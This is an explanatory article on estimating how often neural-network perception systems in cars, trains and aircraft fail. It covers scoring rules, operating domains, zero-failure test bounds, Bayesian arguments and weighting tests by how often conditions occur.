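# Estimating how often perception systems fail in safety-critical operation

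## What a perception failure rate is

A perception system uses sensors and software to turn raw signals, such as camera images or radar echoes, into a description of a machine's surroundings. Cars use perception systems to find pedestrians, trains to find obstacles on the track, and aircraft to find runways and signs. The description usually comes from a neural network, a program trained on labelled examples instead of built from written rules. Neural networks make mistakes, and further training never removes all of them. A perception failure rate is the expected number of these mistakes per stated unit of operation, such as an image, an encounter with a person, an hour or a kilometre.

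### From an image to a detection

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents, from end to end, a system that uses a forward-facing camera to detect pedestrians ahead of a car on a country road. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator of automatic emergency braking, and it runs only in a simulator. When its radar picks up an object, the software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network. The detector returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around a possible pedestrian, and a confidence score. Boxes that score below 0.448 count as no detection. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection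 passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The developers set the detection threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections to at most one per thousand images on their validation data. A lower threshold would detect more people but also report more people who are not there, so a failure rate applies to a network at a particular setting.

### What counts as a failure

The camera can miss a person who is present or raise a false alarm by reporting a person who is not there. The SMIRK developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated braking for a false alarm as less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. A system can also detect a person but report the wrong position (SMIRK's requirements allow an error of 50 cm) or the wrong class, such as a traffic cone instead of a pedestrian.

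To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with reference boxes that mark the true positions. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. The failure count depends on the rule used. In SMIRK's tests, a box that overlaps the person with an IoU of 0.3 is a false alarm, and a miss occurs only when the network draws no box at all. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) labels an image as a failure if any person in it lacks a match of at least 0.5, so the same box would be a miss under that rule. Neither label is much help in judging the braking decision. In one SMIRK example, the box scored 0.3 largely because the reference box reached down to what was probably a single visible pixel of the pedestrian, and braking would have been correct.

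*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a finer scheme, sorting every predicted box into one of six types: correct, wrong class, wrong position, wrong in both, a duplicate of another box, or only background. Misses must be counted separately because an overlooked person has no predicted box. For false alarms, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates boxes that are the wrong size or slightly out of place from ghost detections, on the grounds that an extra box beside a real crowd disrupts driving less than one on an empty road.

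Misses and false alarms also have different denominators. Engineers can divide misses by the number of people present. False alarms have no such total, because an image contains an unlimited number of places where the network correctly reported nothing. SMIRK's developers therefore count them per image.

All of this assumes the reference boxes are right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 17,371 missing boxes in the training set of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, as well as 5,533 misplaced boxes and 829 with the wrong class. If a person has no reference box, the benchmark counts a correct detection of that person as a false alarm and doesn't count a miss at all.

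### Per image, per encounter, per hour, per kilometre

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect no-entry signs during taxiing. The safety target for a malfunctioning alert is one in 1,000 flight hours. To meet that target, the detection component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, but the network inside it may miss the sign in one image out of ten. Both rates describe the same system. The rate per image can be much higher because the software checks twelve images and has to detect the sign in only six.

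Road vehicles show the same gap. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches another that has stopped. The tracker, the software that follows objects from one image to the next, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. The failure rate per image would be the same if those fourteen misses were scattered harmlessly over a minute.

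Converting a failure rate between units requires facts about operation that the detector's test results do not contain. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one image in a thousand contains a false alarm. The resulting 36 false alarms an hour amount to about one every two kilometres at 70 km/h and about one every kilometre at 35 km/h, with the same software. If all 36 images come from one odd shadow, the car has had a single false alarm lasting 3.6 seconds. In SMIRK, the conversion also depends on how often the radar detects something on a collision course, because the network processes images only then.

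Converting a miss rate per encounter into a rate per hour requires knowing how many people the system encounters each hour. A system that misses one in 10,000 pedestrians will fail on average once every 5,000 hours on a road with two encounters an hour, and once every 50 hours on a street with two hundred. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws the general rule from older software practice that engineers may assess a classifier per image and a vehicle per trip, mile or hour, but cannot use these measures interchangeably.

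### Permitted conditions and frequent conditions

A rate also depends on where and when the system runs. Engineers describe this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daytime weather, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The idea comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended it to AI-based systems in general. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ODD consists of parameters with permitted ranges, such as speed or altitude, and relations between them, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

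The operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions and inputs that a system meets in use. If fog lies within the ODD, the system has to cope with it, and the profile specifies how often fog occurs. Christensen and colleagues separate the two when they build an ODD from recorded data. They merge repeated occurrences of the same condition and keep the count as evidence of coverage, but the count does not affect the ODD's boundary.

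Some definitions combine the two ideas. Pai, for example, counts a careful description of the input probabilities among the requirements for defining an ODD. The distinction matters because a failure rate cannot be calculated from an ODD without knowing how often each condition occurs. For example, a camera might miss one pedestrian in 100 in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. On a coastal route where 5% of encounters happen in fog, it would miss about 6 pedestrians in 10,000. On an inland route where 0.5% happen in fog, it would miss about 1.5 in 10,000. Both routes lie within the same ODD. In this example, fog is a condition class, which is one cell in a division of the operating conditions. Its exposure share on the coastal route is 5%, and the conditional failure rate in fog is one in 100.

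The operational profile is older than machine-learned perception. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed it with colleagues in the 1980s as part of software reliability engineering, which measures how often programs fail. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) gives the original purpose as making tests, and the reliability figures that come from them, as realistic as possible. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines the profile as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Its procedure is to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies, record the running time between failures, and state the result in failures per hour of processor time. Slides by Musa (1999) show part of a profile for a telephone service, in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones, and 15% are fax calls.

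Frequencies matter because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures in use. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

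Musa's method has to be adapted for cameras. An engineer can list and count the operations of a telephone service, but nobody can list every image a camera could record along with its probability. Estimates for perception therefore use condition classes.

### Why test accuracy is not a field failure rate

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer asks two experienced testers to measure its accuracy, and each picks 1,000 images. One happens to pick mostly cats, the other mostly dogs. Germany, where the customer will use the program, has about three dogs for every four cats.

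| Test images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The program is the same in all three rows, and neither tester has made a scoring mistake. If the promised accuracy is 90%, the program passes with the first tester and fails with the second. The difference looks worse as error rates, which are 6% and 14%. Either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for dogs and cats by their true proportions. This weighting corrects only for the mix of dogs and cats. If customers' photographs of dogs are darker than the testers', the 85% accuracy for dogs is also wrong for the field.

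Test sets for pedestrian detection seldom match the proportions found on the road, often for good reasons. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. For pedestrians crossing the road, they used ten starting distances between 10 and 100 m equally often, at four speeds and seven angles. Such a grid covers the ODD evenly, which helps to expose weaknesses, but no real road produces pedestrians in those proportions, so the score on the grid does not estimate performance on the road. Even a test set with the right proportions would give errors per image, which would still have to be converted to errors per encounter or per hour.

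### Why engineers treat a fixed program's errors as random

Failure rates are familiar for hardware, where brake pads wear and solder joints crack at times that vary from part to part. The camera in a perception system also ages this way, and its hardware needs its own failure figures. A trained network does not wear out. Unless it keeps learning in service, it gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, so it will repeat an error each time it receives the same image.

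What remains uncertain is which images will arrive. The set of images on which the network fails is fixed when training ends, and the road draws from the possible images according to the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this into a definition for classifiers. The probability of misclassification per random input is

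$$\lambda = \int_{X} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

where X is the set of all possible inputs, I(x) equals 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the probability density of x under the operational profile. I contains no chance at all, since it is a fixed property of the network. All the randomness sits in Op. Zhao adds a second kind of uncertainty, which is ignorance: nobody knows I for more than the tested inputs.

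Two photographs of the same scene are never identical, because sensor noise and slight movements of the car change the pixels. Even a tiny change can alter the network's output. The network may therefore succeed at one moment and fail the next in conditions that an observer would describe the same way, such as "a person at 40 m in daylight", even though it follows a fixed rule.

This reasoning is not standard in aviation. Aviation guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead. The fault trees they recommend, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into a hazard, assign probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai departs from that practice and includes the network's errors in the fault tree, arguing that if inputs occur with some frequency, wrong outputs do too. Wiesbrock reaches a similar conclusion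 from a different premise, that a network infers the most probable answer and is statistical by nature. Pai's argument is stronger because it also applies to software that infers nothing, such as the telephone software Musa measured.

The probability holds only while the network and the profile stay the same. Successive images are also far from independent. If the network misses a person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next, which is nearly identical. Pai assumes independence to set requirements, but states that engineers may not assume it when verifying that a system meets them.

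### The quantities an estimate needs

Estimating the camera's failure rate on the country road requires a scoring rule that defines what counts as a miss or a false alarm, and reference labels good enough to apply it. The rate also needs a unit and a measure of how much operation that unit covers, such as images per second, encounters per hour or average speed. The ODD defines the range of conditions the estimate covers. Within that range, the overall rate is the sum of the conditional failure rates for each class of conditions, weighted by each class's share of exposure. Each conditional rate comes from a finite number of tests, so it has a margin of error, which grows relative to the rate as failures become rarer. Applying a per-image rate to a whole encounter requires a model of how errors cluster within the encounter, and estimating accidents requires the probability that the car, its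 driver or the pedestrian compensates for the camera's failure.

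## Counting failures directly and how much testing that takes

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system in the conditions it will meet in service, count the failures and divide by the amount of operation. If a train's camera misses 12 people in 60,000 encounters, the estimate is one miss in 5,000 encounters. This method doesn't require understanding the neural network. But the test conditions must occur in the same proportions as in service, and the system must stay unchanged throughout. The method also needs failures to count, and a system fit for safety-critical work should produce very few.

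### What a test without failures supports

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p per trial and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record becomes implausible, and engineers usually draw that line at 5%:

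$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is one in 1,000. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so the 95% upper bound on λ is 3/T. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 if the test produces one failure and to 6.3 if it produces two.

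The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test.

Engineers who use the bound as a pass mark must fix the length of the test in advance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a single failure ends such a test and that the engineers must then start a new one. The engineers may not keep driving until the figures look better, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

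The zero-failure test also rejects many systems that meet the requirement. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one time in four.

### Tests that allow for some failures

Wiesbrock gives two formulas for longer tests in which engineers expect failures. The first applies when they want to measure a rate to within a margin d:

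$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

Here p̂ is the estimated failure rate, and z is a quantile of the normal distribution, equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of one miss in 1,000 encounters to within 20% takes about 96,000 encounters, and measuring a rate of one in a million takes about 96 million. Both tests will contain about 96 misses, because the precision depends on the number of failures, so a safer system takes more encounters to measure.

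The second formula applies when engineers want to show that the rate is below a limit p₀ and expect the true rate p to be lower:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma + z_{1-\beta}\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

In this formula, α is the risk of rejecting a system whose rate really is p, and β is the risk of accepting one whose rate is p₀. The standard deviation of a single trial's result is σ at the rate p and σ₀ at the rate p₀. For rare failures, these are very nearly the square roots of p and p₀. Wiesbrock's example is a requirement that a train's detector miss at most one in a million people on the track. Suppose the true rate is half that, and both risks are set at 5%, which makes both values of z equal to 1.645:

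$$n \ge \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{5\times10^{-7}} + 1.645\sqrt{10^{-6}}\right)^2}{(5\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 3.2\times10^{7}$$

Suppose the limit is one missed person per million encounters. In a test of about 32 million encounters, a system at the limit would miss about 32 people and a system at half the limit about 16, so the pass mark is set between them, at 22 misses. The better system would pass this test 95% of the time. A zero-failure test for the same limit takes only 3 million encounters, but the better system would pass it just 22% of the time.

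### Why images are not independent trials

A camera that takes ten images a second records 32 million images in about 37 days. These images provide fewer than 32 million independent trials, because a detector's errors tend to cluster in successive images.

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate. If each encounter produces m images, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two images from the same encounter, then

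$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is 0, every image counts as an independent trial. When ρ is 1, the system gets either all the images in an encounter right or all of them wrong, so the encounter counts as one trial. For 1,000 encounters of 50 images each and a ρ of 0.5, the 50,000 images are worth about 1,960 independent ones. Doubling the camera's frame rate would double the number of images but add almost no evidence.

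A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. The cautious approach is then to count encounters instead of images. If 32 million images without a miss came from 20,000 encounters, the bound is 1.5 misses per 10,000 encounters. Treating the images as independent would give a bound of about one miss per 10 million images, which looks much stronger but is based on the same 20,000 people.

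Encounters can be correlated too. A hundred track workers in the same orange jackets, filmed on one foggy morning, are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Wiesbrock avoids this by drawing each test case afresh from a model of the operating conditions. Recordings from a test drive are not sampled this way, so engineers may have to count a whole day or route as one trial.

### Targets in rail, aviation and road traffic

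Railway standards express safety targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable hazard rates per hour for a single function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges below. The last two columns apply the zero-failure bound to the upper end of each range.

| SIL | Tolerable hazards per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one machine |
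|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door control is a SIL 3 function, while speed control and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, are SIL 4. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, which a thousand trains running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate.

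Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom report that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions. They contrast the SIL rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. That comparison overstates the gap, because accuracy is usually measured per image and hazard rates are measured per hour. Pai's taxiing aircraft could tolerate a miss in one image out of ten. How many errors a system can tolerate depends on how they cluster.

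For civil aircraft, the limit for failures with catastrophic consequences is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the requirement excludes software faults.

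ISO 21448, the main standard for perception in cars, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance when a detector performs poorly in low sun. The standard sets no failure rate. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) found that its binding clauses do not even require developers to quantify risk. Developers choose an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they can justify, and derive validation targets from it, such as a distance to drive without a failure.

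An annex works through the example of automatic emergency braking. The system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The distance to drive without such an event is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

where A_H is the acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted risk of passing a bad system. This is the zero-failure bound again. If human drivers had one rear-end collision per million kilometres, the target would be 3 million kilometres.

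The annex also lets developers take into account that most unwarranted braking harms nobody. If one case in ten led to a collision, the system could brake without cause ten times as often, and the test could be a tenth as long. Putze and colleagues object that this fraction depends on the system under test. A car that uses motorways more often, for example, will brake in different traffic. They add that several kinds of failure can lead to the same harm, so their contributions together must stay within a single limit.

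*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a further step, in which developers break the overall criterion down into targets for each class of scenarios. This exposes weaknesses that an average would hide, but demonstrating the same hourly limit separately in ten classes takes ten times as many hours as demonstrating it once overall.

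### Human performance as a target

European railway rules allow a new system to qualify by comparison with an existing one that has an acceptable safety record. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the human driver can serve as that reference. However, few measurements of driver performance exist.

The data they collect suggest that train drivers' performance is a low standard to meet. In one analysis of accident records from a European region, drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions. In German field experiments, the median distance at which drivers detected a person was 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. A fast train needs far more than 240 m to stop, so the collision figures combine failures to see an obstacle with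 failures to stop in time and do not give a miss rate.

Tagiew and Balaji also present 711 new measurements from two simulators. The 43 participants, all qualified train drivers, had to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide and appeared about 800 m ahead, at train speeds of 40, 100 and 160 km/h. The experiments measured the drivers' reaction time, their distance from the cube when they reacted, and the time left before reaching it.

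These measurements can show whether a camera reacts as early as a driver, but not whether it misses fewer obstacles, because neither the project report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes the drivers overlooked. Even 711 detections with no misses would only have supported a miss rate below 0.4% per cube, and the effective sample is smaller because each driver contributed about 16 measurements. The drivers also knew to expect cubes, which appeared every few minutes and always on straight track, whereas a driver in ordinary service may go months without seeing an obstacle.

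### The argument that testing cannot reach the targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a flight system allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. If the system processes ten inputs a second and every wrong output counts as a system failure, the requirement allows fewer than 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs.

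*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the same arithmetic to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. Accepting 50% confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, would still take about 64 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By comparison, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015.

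The argument is about rare events and evidence gathered before release. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more frequent than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles would be enough to show acceptable injury and crash rates. A modest fleet could also test a perception system against a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, since 30,000 hours without a failure would support the claim that the system meets it.

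Engineers have tried to reduce the testing needed, for example by extrapolating from earlier failures. Failures become rarer as developers find and remove faults, and reliability growth models use this trend to estimate the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show the limits of this approach with test data from a command and control system. Reaching a mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. The frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a model predicts that developers must remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, which only further operation will reveal.

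Redundancy can make system failures much rarer if the redundant programs fail independently. If three such programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli warn that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two detectors that both perform poorly in heavy rain have the same problem, and proving that they rarely fail together takes as long as testing one very reliable detector.

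Testing faster than real time helps in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet the aviation target. There is much less to gain with recorded data from a camera that produces ten images a second, because inputs arrive much more often and someone has to establish the right answer for each image. Accelerated simulation instead concentrates on the conditions in which failures are likely.

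Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving for cars, including redundancy arguments, simulation and splitting a failure into steps that engineers can measure separately. They found open problems or other substantial shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What prior confidence can save

The calculations so far ignore anything known about the system before the test. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who chooses a prior for convenience may unknowingly assume most of the result.

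Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a partial belief: with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. A floor completes the belief, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a test without failures, that distribution places probability θ at ε and the rest just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the number of failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

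$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND example, with a goal 100 times better than the human death rate. An engineer who is 90% confident before testing that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The method saves testing only when prior confidence exceeds about one half, and at 95% confidence the formula gives zero miles.

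The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior. Being 90% confident before the road test that a car will cause about one death in 10 billion miles is a bold claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, such as a monitor that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The historical record of similarly verified systems would then show how much to trust that verification. But such a monitor does little to justify confidence in the camera if it relies on the same camera to detect the pedestrian.

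Once failures occur, the method also requires much more driving than the classical calculation. To support a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claimed failure rate lower than the goal ε. The savings are more practical for machines with modest targets. With a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, the same prior confidence supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 miles after fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, while the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000.

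Miles driven before a software update may not count toward the updated system's failure rate. Retraining changes which images a network fails on, so a strict count restarts at zero. Extrapolating from earlier improvements can't replace a new count, because if an update made the system worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure. Miles driven in one city may also not count in another, because the network stays the same but the images change.

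Zhao and colleagues handle both cases with a second belief, the confidence φ that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. Suppose the car has already driven the 69 million clean miles needed for the first city. If φ is 100%, it needs no further miles in the second. At 99%, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs another 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong belief about the engineering goal applied only to the first city and the belief that the second is probably no worse is weaker.

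Past a certain point, more failure-free miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second. This is because the worst case consistent with a failure-free record is that the car is almost perfect in the first city and just outside the limit in the second. Reducing that doubt requires evidence about how the conditions the car will meet differ between the two cities.

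## Weighting test results by how often conditions occur

Engineers can measure the failure rate separately in each class of conditions and weight the results by how often each class occurs in service. This lets them apply test results to a city with more fog, darkness or crowded crossings. They can also test rare, difficult conditions far more often than those conditions occur, which direct counting does not permit. However, they need to know the share of operation that falls in each class, called its exposure share.

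### The weighted sum

Suppose engineers divide a system's operation into K condition classes, so that every encounter falls into exactly one of them. The failure rate in the field is then

$$\lambda = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k$$

where w_k is the exposure share of class k and p_k is the conditional failure rate in that class. The formula involves no approximation. It is the integral that Dong and colleagues use to define a failure rate, with the possible inputs grouped into classes. The shares must add up to 1 and match the unit of the failure rates. If p_k is a rate per encounter, w_k has to be a fraction of encounters, which may differ from the fraction of hours because fewer people go out walking in fog.

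The table below applies the formula to a pedestrian detector. Foggy nights count as fog.

| Condition | Exposure share | Misses per encounter | Share × miss rate | Fraction of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.80 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% |
| Night | 0.18 | 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 27% |
| Fog | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻² | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 61% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

One encounter in 50 happens in fog, but fog accounts for 61% of the misses. If fog's share of encounters doubles to 4% and the share on clear days falls to 78%, the overall miss rate rises by 60%, to about 1.06 × 10⁻³, with the same detector. Halving the miss rate in fog would lower the original overall rate by 30%, compared with only 6% for halving it on clear days.

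The exposure shares come from sources such as weather records and traffic counts, which contain errors. Each percentage point that engineers wrongly assign to clear days instead of fog lowers the estimate by 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 30% of the total. If engineers can tell from the records only that fog's share is between 1% and 4%, the total is between 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.06 × 10⁻³, and further camera testing will not narrow that range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same sum to groups of language models that work together. When the usage log is short, it uses a set of possible profiles instead of just one.

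### Dividing the tests among the classes

If the tests are independent and the exposure shares are exact, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

where n_k is the number of tests in class k. One more test in that class reduces the variance by w_k²p_k(1 − p_k)/[n_k(n_k + 1)]. The best plan therefore gives each successive test to the class where this reduction is currently largest. For a fixed total number of tests, the result is

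$$n_k \propto w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule for surveys in 1934. When failures are rare, the square root is almost exactly √p_k. The miss rate in fog is 200 times the rate on clear days, so the rule gives fog about 14 times as many tests per unit of exposure share as clear days. The table compares three ways of dividing 100,000 test encounters.

| Allocation | Clear day | Night | Fog | 95% margin of error |
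|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exposure | 80,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | ±24% |
| Equal numbers | 33,333 | 33,333 | 33,333 | ±17% |
| Neyman's rule | 48,500 | 34,500 | 17,000 | ±15% |

A test that sampled conditions in proportion to how often they occur would need about 240,000 encounters to match the precision of Neyman's rule. However, 2,000 encounters in fog produce only about 40 misses, and the estimated overall miss rate depends mostly on those 40.

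When some tests cost more than others, *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) divides each class's allotment by the square root of the cost of one test in that class. If a fog encounter costs nine times as much to stage as any other, fog's share of the tests falls from 17% to 6%, but those tests still take 38% of the budget.

Using Neyman's rule requires knowing the conditional failure rates, which are what the tests are supposed to measure. Engineers can estimate these rates with a small pilot first, but the resulting estimates may be badly off. In the example, 1,000 pilot encounters on clear days have a 90% chance of producing no misses. If there are no misses, the estimated variance for clear days is zero, and the rule assigns no further tests to clear days, even though they should get almost half.

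Morikawa and colleagues simulated five classes with error rates from 2% to 35%. Allocating tests according to the variances estimated in a small pilot gave a mean squared error 4 to 38 times that of the ideal allocation, while testing every class equally gave only 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Their own method came within about 15% of the ideal. It randomly draws a plausible variance for each class and gives the next test to the class where the drawn variance implies the largest reduction in error. The distribution it draws from stays wide until the class has had enough tests. Safety-critical failure rates are far lower than those in the simulation, so a small pilot would be even less informative.

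Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, recommend proportional allocation, the simpler method, unless the model's predictions are well calibrated. They estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many datasets from small labelled samples, after sorting the images into ten groups by predicted accuracy. Proportional allocation was never worse than picking images at random, and was about ten times as efficient on one dataset but no better on another. Neyman's rule sometimes did worse than random selection because the variances it used came from the network's own poorly calibrated confidence scores.

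That advice does not apply to rare failures. In the three-condition example, proportional allocation reduces the variance by only about 1% compared with random selection, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from chance within each class. Neyman's rule reduces it by 59%. If engineers cannot guess the failure rates even roughly, running equal numbers of tests in each class is safer than a proportional split or a small pilot.

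The calculation changes if the system passes every test. The worst case consistent with a clean record puts all the failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its exposure share, so the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is

$$3 \times \max_k \frac{w_k}{n_k}$$

If 100,000 encounters are tested in proportion to exposure and none results in a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for direct counting. Under Neyman's rule, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ because clear days receive fewer tests than their share of exposure. Extra tests in fog improve the measurement of a failure rate but weaken the bound from a failure-free test.

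### Re-weighting existing results

Engineers can correct existing test results for an unrepresentative mix of conditions by weighting them. They assign each test to a condition class and multiply its result by the class's share of operating exposure divided by the class's share of the test set. Wiesbrock notes that adding these condition labels is easier than building a new representative test set.

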